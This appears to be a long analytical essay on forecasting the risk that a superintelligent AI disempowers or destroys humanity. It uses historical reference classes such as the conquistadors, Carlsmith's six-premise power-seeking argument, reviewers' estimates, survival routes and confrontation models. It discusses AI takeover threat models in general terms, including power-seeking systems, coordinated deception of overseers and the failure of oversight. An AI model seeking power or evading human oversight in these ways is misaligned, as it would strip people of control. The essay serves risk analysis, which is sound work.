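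People caused most of these extinctions by accident, through hunting or by taking over land, and most other species survive because nobody has much reason to eliminate them. Humans have a wide range, a large population and a varied diet, all of which protect a species, according to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. But unlike other animals, humans could threaten a rival with nuclear weapons or build a second superintelligence, which might give the rival a reason to eliminate them.

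In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo compares an AI takeover to the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early 1500s, in which people lost to other people. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later he took the Aztec capital, a city of more than 200,000. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured the emperor at their meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and by 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, sometimes from enemies with more cannon.

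Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can conquer a large part of the world with technology and cunning only somewhat better than its opponents'. An AI might therefore win without a miraculous weapon. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés' equipment and training could have taken Mexico, and guesses that they would have lacked the necessary experience. The Portuguese had spent a century capturing ports around Africa, while the Aztecs and Incas had never met such invaders. He also argues that he did not pick only the winners, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas.

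A reader objected under the essay that disease was the main cause of the conquests. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his successor before Pizarro arrived, which set off a civil war between two surviving sons. Europeans failed to conquer most African societies until the late 19th century, although many of those societies had no better technology than the Aztecs. The reader attributed this to Africans' immunity to Old World diseases. Kokotajlo at first added the caveat that such conquests happen in times of chaos. He withdrew it after reading three long history books, and repeated in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall opinion hadn't changed.

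Disease played no part in Afonso's victories, which supports Kokotajlo, but Afonso captured ports and left the empires behind them standing. Both times a small force took over a whole society, an epidemic was under way. The African failures should also be counted, and they lower the success rate. The conquests show that a small force can take over quickly, but they are poor evidence of how often one would succeed.

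The conquerors also relied on local allies. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, about 1,000 Spaniards fought beside 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, and the Spanish later betrayed them. As a parallel, Kokotajlo suggests imagining a war between ordinary humans and humans with AI advisers, after which the advisers turn out to be in charge.

Neither people died out, but the outcome was a catastrophe as well as disempowerment. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. The conquerors wanted labour and tribute, which gave them a reason to keep people alive. A superintelligence might need human workers at first and then replace them with machines.

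Sceptics prefer to count failed predictions of doom. Every prediction that humanity would end by a date now past has failed, and if there were 100 of them, Laplace's rule would give the next one a 1/102 chance of coming true, or about 1%. Nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction, so predictions of disasters that some people would survive are more informative. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins recall half a century of warnings that population growth might make civilisation collapse, whereas research increasingly suggests that the population will peak and begin to fall this century.

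Such failures are a reason to distrust clever arguments for disaster, but they are evidence about how reliable people's predictions are, not about what a superintelligence could do. Counting them together also treats preachers who named the day like researchers who gave only a probability. People prevented some of the predicted disasters by acting on the warnings, as governments did when they banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

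Others treat superintelligence as one more new technology. If a thousand important inventions have come into use and none has wiped out humanity, Laplace's rule gives the next one a chance of about 0.1%. But most inventions couldn't kill everyone however badly people used them. Someone who counts only those that might, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, may be left with about five. Laplace's rule then gives 1/7, or 14%, and the 95% upper limit is 45%. (With so few trials the limit has to come from the full formula and not from 3/n.)

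Some people feared that a particle collider might create a black hole or start another process that would destroy the Earth. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that published estimates of the risk from one machine ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 million. Physicists could also point out that cosmic rays constantly collide at much higher energies without harm. This gave them a very large record of harmless collisions to draw on, and there is no comparable record for superintelligence.

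| Reference class | Record | Base rate | What the rate describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other kinds of human | 3 of 3 extinct | 80% | Extinction of a species that meets a more capable one |
| Vertebrates since 1900 | 543 of 29,400 extinct | 1.8% | Extinction of a species under human dominance |
| Aztec and Inca empires | 2 of 2 lost control, 0 of 2 peoples extinct | 75% for loss of control, 25% for extinction | Outcome of a direct confrontation |
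| Predictions of doom | 0 of 100 (assumed) | 1% | Chance that a given prediction comes true |
| All important technologies | 0 of 1,000 (assumed) | 0.1% | Extinction by a given technology |
| Technologies that might kill everyone | 0 of 5 (assumed) | 14% | Extinction by a given technology of this kind |

The rate for vertebrates is a plain frequency, and all the others come from Laplace's rule. The highest rate is 800 times the lowest, partly because the rates measure different things. The rates for the empires, for example, apply only if a confrontation takes place.

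A forecaster can combine more than one class. Suppose she is estimating the chance of extinction if a superintelligence exists, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the other kinds of human are the right comparison and a 90% chance that ordinary technologies are. Her estimate is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 0.1%, or about 8%, nearly all of it from the comparison she considers unlikely. To defend an estimate far below 1%, she would have to be almost certain that the other kinds of human are irrelevant.

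### Extrapolating from wars

Another approach extrapolates from smaller disasters to a size that nobody has seen. The scientist Lewis Fry Richardson found that the sizes of wars roughly follow a power law, in which the chance that a war exceeds x deaths is proportional to x^(−α). With an α of 0.5, wars a hundred times as large are ten times as rare. A war that killed all 8 billion people would be 8,000 times as large as one that killed a million, so the chance that a war that passes a million deaths goes on to kill everyone is 8,000^(−α). That is 1.1% if α is 0.5, 0.0125% if it is 1, and 0.00014% if it is 1.5.

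Published fits support the high end. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) examined the 51 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 with at least 7,061 battle deaths, and found an exponent of 1.53, give or take 0.07. This exponent describes how common wars of a given size are. The exponent for the chance of *exceeding* that size is 1 lower, so α is 0.53 and the answer is 0.85%, with a range from about 0.5% to 1.6%. Using 1.53 as α would make the answer 8,000 times too small.

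Other data give similar values. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) gives exponents from 1.54 to 1.64 for three conflict databases, which puts the answer between 0.3% and 0.8%. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) gives 1.5 to 1.7 for whole wars, but about 2.5 for separate events within one war. The 2.5 figure, which corresponds to an α of 1.5, would be the wrong one to use here.

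The 2019 fit implies about two wars above a million battle deaths per century. If each had a 0.85% chance of killing everyone, the total chance would be about 1.7% per century, several times the superforecasters' figure for AI. That figure shouldn't be taken literally, because the same formula gives a war above a million deaths a 0.25% chance of killing 80 billion people, ten times as many as exist. The largest war in the data, the Second World War, had 16.6 million battle deaths according to *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025), so the estimate assumes the formula holds for a war almost 500 times as large as any observed.

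Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, cap war deaths at the world's population, since no war can kill more people than exist. They convert the capped figures into a quantity without an upper limit, fit a distribution to the extreme cases and convert the result back. Even with the cap, their estimate of average deaths per war is considerably higher than the average in the historical record, because the record is too short to contain a representative share of the very worst wars. The book version, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), focuses on conflicts with more than 50,000 victims when scaled to today's population, equivalent to about 5,000 in the 18th century.

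They mainly disagree with people who believe in a "long peace", a lasting decline in violence. If war has become rarer or milder, a formula fitted to two centuries of data overstates the present risk. Cirillo and Taleb found no trend in the gaps between major conflicts, and the 2019 study found the sizes and timing of wars consistent with an unchanging process. By the 2019 fit, an interstate war as large as the Second World War happens about once in 216 years, so even if nothing has changed, the chance of none in the 81 years since 1945 is 69%. The absence of such a war since then could therefore reflect a real decline or luck.

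Neither side's answer would apply well to a superintelligent rival. Human wars end when one side surrenders, runs out of money or gets what it wanted, and no army has had a reason to hunt down every survivor worldwide. A rival that wanted to eliminate humanity might not stop for any of these reasons.

### Hostile civilisations in the galaxy

The best-known estimate for an extraterrestrial rival uses the record of human invasions. *Estimating the prevalence of malicious extraterrestrial civilizations* (Caballero, 2022) estimates the risk of sending radio messages to planets that might be inhabited. Caballero assumes that aliens would be as likely to attack us as we would be to attack them once we could travel to nearby stars. He expects humanity to reach that point as a "Type-1" civilisation, which uses 10¹⁶ watts, about 320 times today's consumption.

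Caballero found that 51 countries had invaded another between 1915 and 2022. He multiplied each country's share of all invasions by its share of the world's military spending. The United States, for example, accounts for 8.9% of the invasions and 38% of the spending, which gives 3.4%. He added up the products and went on as follows.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that present-day humanity would invade | Sum of the products (about 5.1%) ÷ 195 countries | 0.026%, with an upper limit of 0.028% |
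| Chance for a Type-1 civilisation | 0.028%, falling by 1.15% a year for 259.5 years | 0.0014% |
| Hostile civilisations in the galaxy | 0.0014% × 15,785 civilisations | 0.22 |
| Chance that a messaged planet has one | 0.0014% × 15,785 ÷ 40 billion habitable planets | 0.0000000552% as published |

The last line contains an error, because Caballero's own inputs give about 1 in 180 billion, a hundredth of the published 1 in 1.8 billion. He compares the published figure with the yearly chance of an asteroid impact like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs, 1 in 100 million, and concludes that humanity could send 18 messages before the two risks were equal. With the corrected figure, it could send about 1,800. Either way, the comparison is odd because one risk is per message and the other is per year.

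The 0.026% in the first line doesn't depend on how many invasions there were, because Caballero uses each country's *share* of invasions. If every country had invaded ten times as often, the shares and the result would be the same. Dividing by the number of countries, 195, also makes humanity look more peaceful the more countries there are. The formula printed in the paper is a weighted average. It would divide by the total of the spending shares instead and give about 5.8%, over 200 times as much, but neither figure is the probability that humanity would invade anyone.

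Invasions became rarer by 1.15% a year over about five decades while energy use grew. Caballero then extends that decline for another two and a half centuries, which makes the result twenty times smaller. The number of civilisations, 15,785, is the upper limit of another researcher's estimate, and nobody has yet observed one.

But the weakest assumption is that aliens resemble human states. Caballero acknowledged in VICE's *There Are 4 ‘Malicious Extraterrestrial Civilizations’ in Milky Way, Researcher Estimates* that we don't know the minds of extraterrestrials and that they might lack our empathy. The headline's four civilisations come from assuming that every civilisation is like present-day humanity (0.028% × 15,785 = 4.42). Caballero had left that figure out of his paper because civilisations at our level couldn't reach us.

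The review *SETI in 2022* (2024) describes Taylor's rebuttal, *Malicious aliens and why Caballero's estimates about them should be rejected* (2022), as a criticism of the methodology. The journal version of Caballero's paper, *Estimating the Prevalence of Malicious Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (2025), keeps the comparison with asteroids and adds a second argument. It estimates the IQ of an advanced civilisation, applies the relationship between intelligence and aggression found in humans, and concludes that the chance of attack is negligible. That relationship comes from people who differ modestly in intelligence and share the same evolved emotions, so it is a weak guide to any superintelligence, alien or artificial.

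The physicist Stephen Hawking, quoted by VICE, was much more pessimistic. He thought a visit by aliens would go much as Columbus' landing did for Native Americans. He and Caballero could both be right, because Caballero estimated how likely an attack is, while Hawking described what happens to the weaker side after the stronger one arrives.

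## Breaking the threat into steps and multiplying

People who distrust comparisons with past cases can use decomposition, which means splitting the feared event into steps and multiplying their probabilities, as in the four-link chain from rival to extinction. The best-known example for AI, from 2021, estimated a chance of about 5% that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070, with catastrophic results. Its reviewers' estimates ranged from one in five million to more than three in four. Decomposition shows which steps people disagree about, though it hasn't produced agreement.

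### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, set out the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). His steps describe how the AI goes wrong in more detail than those four links do. The argument concerns advanced, planning, strategically aware (APS) systems. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans, and it understands what gaining power over people would allow it to do. It need not be superintelligent, because it can be worse than people at other things.

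| Premise (by 2070, assuming the earlier ones) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 13.5% |
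| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith explains each number briefly. He doubts the second premise a little because companies might get the same work from collections of specialised programs, none of which plans strategically. On the third, he expects it to be very hard to build a system that is safe in every situation. But developers only need one that behaves well in the situations it actually meets, and he thinks ordinary testing would expose many faults.

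In his fourth estimate, he allows for "warning shots", smaller accidents that alert people in time, but he is pessimistic about how governments would respond, given their record on climate change. For the fifth, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, and far short of ending human power.

He uses Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, so his 5% includes futures in which people live on under AI rule. It therefore isn't comparable with the superforecasters' 0.38%, which is for extinction.

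Small changes in the probability of each premise can change the product a lot. Adding ten percentage points to each, and capping the last at 100%, gives 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 1, or 12.7%. Subtracting ten points from each gives 0.55 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.55 × 0.3 × 0.85, or 1.6%. The first result is almost eight times the second, yet few people could say with confidence whether a premise like the third deserves 30%, 40% or 50%. When Carlsmith entered his own low and high estimates, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind.

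In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Modest increases are enough to double the risk in this way, since adding about seven points to every premise would produce the new total. Progress in AI also affects some premises much more than others. A reader who now treats the first two as certain and keeps Carlsmith's other four numbers gets 9.9%. Further news about what AI can do would then change the total only if it also affected the later premises, which are about control.

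### How reviewers filled in the same steps

Twelve readers reviewed the report, and most gave their own probability for each premise. Half of them put the total at 2% or less, and four put it above 10%. The totals ranged from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute).

In a second review, people with a forecasting record assessed the argument. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters. In September 2022, 21 of them, ten with expertise in AI, each worked through the premises alone. They then discussed the questions with other superforecasters on a shared platform, and everyone could revise their answers until May 2023. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports the medians of the final answers.

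The table compares them with Carlsmith's figures and those of four reviewers: Thorstad, the AI forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, and the researcher Ben Garfinkel. The numbered columns are the six premises.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
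| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive explains little of the range. One anonymous reviewer was more than 99% sure that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 and still put the total below 0.001%. The philosopher David Wallace put feasibility at only 10%, yet his total was 2%. The large disagreements are over the third and fifth premises. Thorstad's estimates for those two alone make his total 32,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's. He wanted a better argument for "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with almost any goal will find power useful and so seek it. He also doubted that humanity would stay disempowered permanently.

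Much of the reviewers' disagreement is about whether people could correct an AI that had begun to misbehave. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who put the total at 0.5%, thought correction would be fairly easy unless AI improved explosively or many systems kept up a coordinated deception for a long time. He expected many companies and governments to be involved, with better computer security and other AI systems to help. Soares expected civilisation to respond incompetently even to clear warnings. He also thought that only a narrow range of ability would let an AI do enormous damage while people could still stop it. If he is right, the first trillion-dollar accident may come too late for people to act on it.

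The superforecasters gave the first three steps a combined probability of 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. But they gave the fourth and fifth a combined probability of 1.25%, compared with his 26%. They expected companies to have strong reasons to build systems that are hard to make safe, but they also expected people to contain the consequences.

The forecasters also gave only 40% to the last premise, though individual answers in the first round ranged from 0.1% to 100%. Carlsmith considers this premise largely a question of ethics and sees less reason to defer to forecasters on it. That seems right, since a good record of predicting elections and wars is little evidence that someone can judge whether rule by machines would be a tragedy. Replacing their 40% with his 95% raises the product of their answers from 0.2% to 0.5%.

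That product of 0.2% is a fifth of the 1% the superforecasters gave as their total. A gap like this can appear even if everyone multiplies correctly. Suppose three people judge two steps. Ann says 90% and 10%, Ben says 10% and 90%, and Carla says 10% and 10%. The median for each step is 10%, and multiplying the medians gives 1%. But multiplying each person's own two numbers gives totals of 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%.

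The product can also be higher than the total. In the first round, the superforecasters' median answers multiplied to 0.9%, three times their median total of 0.3%. By May 2023 the product had fallen to 0.2% while the total had risen to 1%. The group therefore became less worried by the first measure and more worried by the second, though some of the change may come from the extra people who joined.

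A few individuals also contradicted themselves. One superforecaster's six answers multiply to 0.4%, but that person gave a total of 15%. Another's multiply to 0.007%, but the total they gave was 5%. Each total equals that forecaster's answer on the fifth premise, so both may have just repeated that answer.

Carlsmith moved his estimate only somewhat towards the superforecasters'. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he was unsure how far to trust their record on long-term questions, and he already knew that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. But he accepts that if higher numbers from them would have made him more confident, lower numbers have to make him at least slightly less so.

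### The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics say that long chains of steps bias the answer downwards. Their objection combines several complaints, which Carlsmith discusses under the name "multiple stage fallacy", a term from Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares' co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

One problem with this method is that people hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so every added step lowers the total. Suppose an event has ten steps, and each is 97% likely once the earlier ones have happened. The event's true probability is 0.97¹⁰, or 74%. A cautious forecaster who puts every step at 85%, 12 points too low, gets 0.85¹⁰, or 20%, which is 54 points too low.

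People also forget to assume the earlier steps. Carlsmith's fifth premise is about whether AI would disempower everyone in a world where AI systems have already sought power and done a trillion dollars of damage, despite any earlier warnings. Someone who pictures today's world instead may find the idea absurd, but the precautions that make disempowerment seem unlikely today would already have failed at least once.

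The last worry is that the product leaves out other routes to catastrophe, which makes it a lower bound, as with the four-link chain. Carlsmith agrees, and would add a percentage point or two for cases such as scientists building a dangerous system out of curiosity, without the strong incentives of the second premise. Lifland would add more, since he gave 30% to Carlsmith's scenario and 35% to 40% to any existential catastrophe caused by AI. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, well below the 65% he gave as his total, and he was among the reviewers who raised the multiple-stage worry.

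Carlsmith's main reply, in the EA Forum discussion under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, is that leaving a claim whole has its own bias, because it can hide how many separate things have to be true. A person who answers one question about an AI takeover may picture a single vivid story and not notice that it needs six conditions. Some events really do need many conditions, and their probability should be low.

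Carlsmith also rewrote the argument with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. Another version, about how humanity avoids the catastrophe, gives about a 95% chance of avoiding it. These results match the original, but they are weak evidence against the fallacy because he chose all the numbers himself and tried to keep them consistent. He concedes that the exercise probably doesn't remove much bias. A better test would give the short version to one group and the long version to another.

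The superforecasters also answered a two-step version, which allows a rough comparison. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it exists by then, a 6% chance that losing control of it destroys or drastically curtails humanity's future by 2200. These multiply to 2.4%, more than ten times the 0.2% from the six medians. The fallacy could explain part of the gap, but so could the extra 130 years and the different definitions.

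Forecasters can choose how many steps to use. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument with separate preconditions, such as an AI knowing that it is an AI and knowing whether it is in training or in use. A forecaster who gave each precondition its own probability would multiply more numbers to estimate the chance of the same event.

Soares also complained that Carlsmith put the burden on the wrong side. Carlsmith's argument lists several things that must all go wrong for humanity to lose, but one could instead list the things that must all go right for it to survive. If there are six things on the list and each has an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all six happen is 0.8⁶, or 26%. On Carlsmith's kind of list, that is the chance of disaster. On the other kind, it is the chance of survival, and the chance of disaster is 74%. Two forecasters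 can therefore give 80% for every step and reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about whether disaster or survival requires all the steps.

### Counting the routes to survival

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from survival but structure the argument differently from Soares. They name four routes by which humanity could survive AI, so that humanity is destroyed only if all four fail.

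| Route | How humanity survives | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Building extremely powerful AI proves too hard | AI is improving fast, with great money and talent behind it, and may begin to improve itself |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research that would lead to it | The whole world must agree, though each country would gain by continuing |
| Alignment | The goals of powerful AI systems keep them from destroying humanity | Competition for resources and human efforts to control AI create conflict |
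| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable systems that want to destroy humanity | The more powerful the systems, the more reliable the safeguards must be |

Cappelen and colleagues compare the four routes to slices of Swiss cheese, a common image in accident prevention, where an accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. If each route has a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all four fail and humanity is destroyed is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each has a 90% chance of failing, it is 0.9⁴, or 65.6%.

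They conclude that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence in these routes to rule out a significant risk. The arithmetic alone doesn't show this, because a person who gives each route a moderate 68% chance of working gets a total risk of about 1%. But 68% is demanding over the few thousand years they consider, since a ban or a method of finding and disabling dangerous machines would have to keep working for all that time.

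Their "doom" covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and futures in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. It excludes futures where AI systems hold political power but leave people considerable personal freedom, which would count as disempowerment under Carlsmith's fifth premise.

The philosopher Rory Svarc defends the alignment route, arguing that conflicting goals needn't lead to destruction. States have conflicting goals and seek power, yet most don't try to wipe each other out. Cappelen and colleagues reply that peace between states depends partly on deterrence, which works only while each side can seriously hurt the other. They say humanity might be unable to hurt a superintelligence. They accept Svarc's general point and claim only that alignment could well fail, not that it almost certainly will.

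Another philosopher, Leonard Dung, made the reverse of the complaint about missing routes in Carlsmith's argument, arguing that an incomplete list of routes to survival makes the risk look too large. Dung gives the example of a world with many superintelligent systems, where those with good goals restrain the others. This doesn't fit neatly under oversight, because no human detects or disables anything.

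Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth route. How much it lowers the risk depends on how likely each route is to fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, adding the fifth halves the risk, from 6.25% to 3.1%. If each has a 90% chance, it cuts the risk by only a tenth, from 65.6% to 59%.

They use a simple model to explain why many systems might be safer than one. Suppose that a superintelligence has a 20% chance of sharing humanity's goals. If there is only one, humanity has a 20% chance of surviving. If there are many and they bargain peacefully, about a fifth of them will share humanity's goals and secure about a fifth of the resources, so humanity survives with a smaller share. But the systems might fight instead, or the hostile ones might find it easy to kill everyone before their rivals could react. Safety measures might also make safe systems weaker than unsafe ones.

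They agree with Dung that their result is in principle an upper bound, but doubt that it is far too high. They compare it to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. A host who has considered illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter has covered most of the reasons for staying away. The comparison makes the method look more reliable than it is, because hosts have seen many guests stay away and know the usual reasons. Nobody has watched a civilisation survive superintelligence, so there is no way to tell how complete a list of four or five routes to survival is.

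The figure is also not an upper bound on every danger from AI. Cappelen and colleagues mention that the United States and China might fight a nuclear war over the race to build powerful AI, even if a technical plateau kept both from ever building it.

Dung suggests using estimates like Carlsmith's as a lower bound and estimates from survival stories as an upper bound. The true risk lies between the two only if both describe the same event and their probabilities are right. But their definitions of doom differ, and the bounds are often too far apart to help. For example, someone who accepts Carlsmith's numbers but gives each of the four routes to survival a 90% chance of failing gets a range of 5% to 66%.

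### When one failure makes the next more likely

Multiplying the separate chances of failure is correct only if the failures are independent. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, each of the four routes to survival has a 90% chance of failing, because scientific barriers have proved weak and there is little time to pass laws or test safeguards. If it is slow, each has a 10% chance of failing. Assume the routes are otherwise independent.

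Each route then has a 50% chance of failing overall, the average of 90% and 10%. But the chance that all four fail is 0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴, or 32.8%. That is more than five times the 6.25% it would be if the routes were independent.

| Route | Chance of failing, taken alone | Chance of failing if the earlier routes have failed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 50% | 82% |
| Third | 50% | 89% |
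| Fourth | 50% | 90% |
| All four | 6.25% | 32.8% |

The numbers in the last column rise because each failure is evidence that progress is fast. After one failure, the probability of fast progress is 90%, so the second route fails with a probability of 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10%, or 82%. A forecaster who thinks about each route separately and writes down 50% four times will get the wrong total, because the right total requires the probability of each failure *given* the earlier ones.

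The same mistake lowers estimates in Carlsmith's chain. If governments have failed to prevent a trillion dollars of damage, they are probably less competent than expected, which should raise the probability of the fifth premise.

Some failures make later ones less likely. An AI that tries to seize power and fails might frighten governments into a worldwide ban, so a failure of alignment could make the cultural route more likely to succeed. Cappelen and colleagues recommend preparing for this, so that a serious accident leads to a ban on more powerful systems. They doubt that unrest over lost jobs would lead to a worldwide ban, because protests in one country do little to change policy in another. Carlsmith's warning shots depend on the same kind of reaction. The product is therefore too low if the common causes that make several safeguards fail together have a stronger effect than the lessons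 people learn from the first failure, and too high if they have a weaker one.

### Mapping the pathways without numbers

Engineers who study nuclear power plants use a fault tree, which can show several routes to a disaster and how each would happen. A chain shows only one route, and a list of survival routes shows little about how the disaster would happen. The accident is at the top of the tree, and the events that could cause it branch out below. The branches meet at "gates". An AND gate means that all the events below it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

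Suppose two independent projects each have a 30% chance of building a dangerous AI. Only one needs to succeed, so an OR gate joins them, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. If the disaster also requires containment to fail, which has a 40% chance, an AND gate gives 0.51 × 0.4, or 20.4%.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for an AI that repeatedly improves itself until it can dominate the world. They called the model ASI-PATH. An AND gate joins six conditions near the top:

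- a superintelligence can arise through self-improvement;
- somebody builds the "seed" AI that starts the process;
- attempts to contain it fail;
- its designers fail to give it safe goals;
- it doesn't develop safe goals by itself;
- nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

Below these conditions, the tree lists the ways each could come about. Barrett and Baum also marked where people could intervene, for example with review boards for risky research or other AI systems that act as enforcers.

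The tree assigns no probabilities and treats each condition as either true or false. Barrett and Baum considered many of the quantities highly uncertain and thought that estimating them rigorously would take much more research. They offered the tree as a way to see which events to watch for and where to act. Five years later, Carlsmith argued instead for rough numbers, which he thought communicate better than phrases like "significant risk". Readers can mistake rough numbers for precise ones, but without numbers, two people can agree on every branch of the tree while one thinks the risk is 0.1% and the other thinks it is 50%.

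Several recent works also map the dangers without multiplying probabilities. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans by who intends it: states, other institutions, individuals, the AI itself, or nobody. Humanity has to avoid all five. Even if it had an independent 95% chance of avoiding each, its chance of avoiding them all would be 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

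This is closer to Soares' picture than to the Swiss cheese model, although Critch and Tsimerman don't contradict Cappelen and colleagues. A safeguard may block one path to disaster and leave others open. For example, perfect alignment would stop an AI from choosing to kill people but might not stop a government from ordering it to.

Adding up the risks from separate categories is also difficult, because the categories overlap. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides the dangers into misuse by people, AI systems with the wrong goals, and gradual damage to society as a whole. Grey and Segerie stress that each can worsen the others and that most real cases will be mixtures. Competition between companies, for example, makes every kind of danger more likely. As with the 18 risks that the MIT panel rated, a separate probability for each category wouldn't be enough to work out the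 total.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) also traces several pathways and examines why safeguards might fail at each stage. It separately considers whether people could preserve enough to recover afterwards. Carlsmith's fifth premise includes that question in the word "permanently". A forecaster who thinks AI has a 40% chance of taking control at that stage, and that people would regain it half the time, should enter 20% for the premise. That would cut Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 2.6%.

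## Modelling the confrontation itself

The outcome of a confrontation is the part of the estimate with the least evidence behind it. One of Carlsmith's reviewers put the chance that AI systems already doing great damage would go on to disempower humanity at 0.5%, and another put it at 95%. Instead of guessing, forecasters can borrow a formula that converts a capability gap into a result, such as those for chess, rivalry over a prize or battles. These formulas are easy to apply to a superintelligence, and the answers look exact. At best they give humanity's chance of winning, which is lower than its chance of surviving, because the losers of a conflict often live.

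### Elo ratings

Chess federations measure players' strength with a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised around 1960. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, the weaker player's expected score in a game is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A gap of 400 points gives 1/11, or 9.1%. A gap of 800 gives 1/101, or about 1%, and a gap of 2,400, roughly the distance between a world champion and a complete beginner, gives one in a million. Every 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten.

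Elo checked his system against human tournaments, where most opponents are within a few hundred points of each other. The curve is reliable in that range because such players meet often. Much wider gaps are nearly impossible to check. By the rule of three, confirming that the weaker side's chance is as low as one in a million would take three million games in which it never won or drew. FIDE, the international chess federation, has long counted most gaps above 400 points as 400 when it updates ratings.

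Using the curve here would require rating humanity and the rival on the same scale, and ratings come only from results. The two have never competed, and no series of opponents of intermediate strength connects them. The formula also assumes that a single number captures each side's ability, and that both sides start from equal positions and play by the same rules.

### Contests and battles

Economists who study lawsuits, lobbying and war often use a contest success function. In the best-known version, which the economist Gordon Tullock introduced, the weaker side has resources x, the stronger side has resources y, and the weaker side wins with probability

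x^m / (x^m + y^m)

The exponent m describes how decisive an advantage in resources is. If m is 0, each side has an even chance of winning, whatever its resources. As m rises, the better-equipped side's chance of winning approaches 100%. For a side at a 100-to-1 disadvantage, the choice of m changes the estimated chance of winning almost a thousandfold.

| m | Calculation | Weaker side's chance |
|---|---|---|
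| 0.5 | 1 / (1 + 10) | 9.1% |
| 1 | 1 / (1 + 100) | 1% |
| 2 | 1 / (1 + 10,000) | 0.01% |

The Elo curve is the special case in which m is 1 and a player's strength is 10^(rating/400), so an 800-point gap and a 100-to-1 disadvantage both give about 1%.

Economists usually choose a convenient value for m instead of measuring it, and a value estimated from one kind of contest may not fit another. We have no data from which to estimate it for a war with a superintelligence. The formula also requires both sides' resources to be measured in the same unit. People own nearly all the factories, power stations and weapons today, while the rival's advantage would be in thinking, and nobody knows how many power stations would offset a hundredfold advantage in reasoning.

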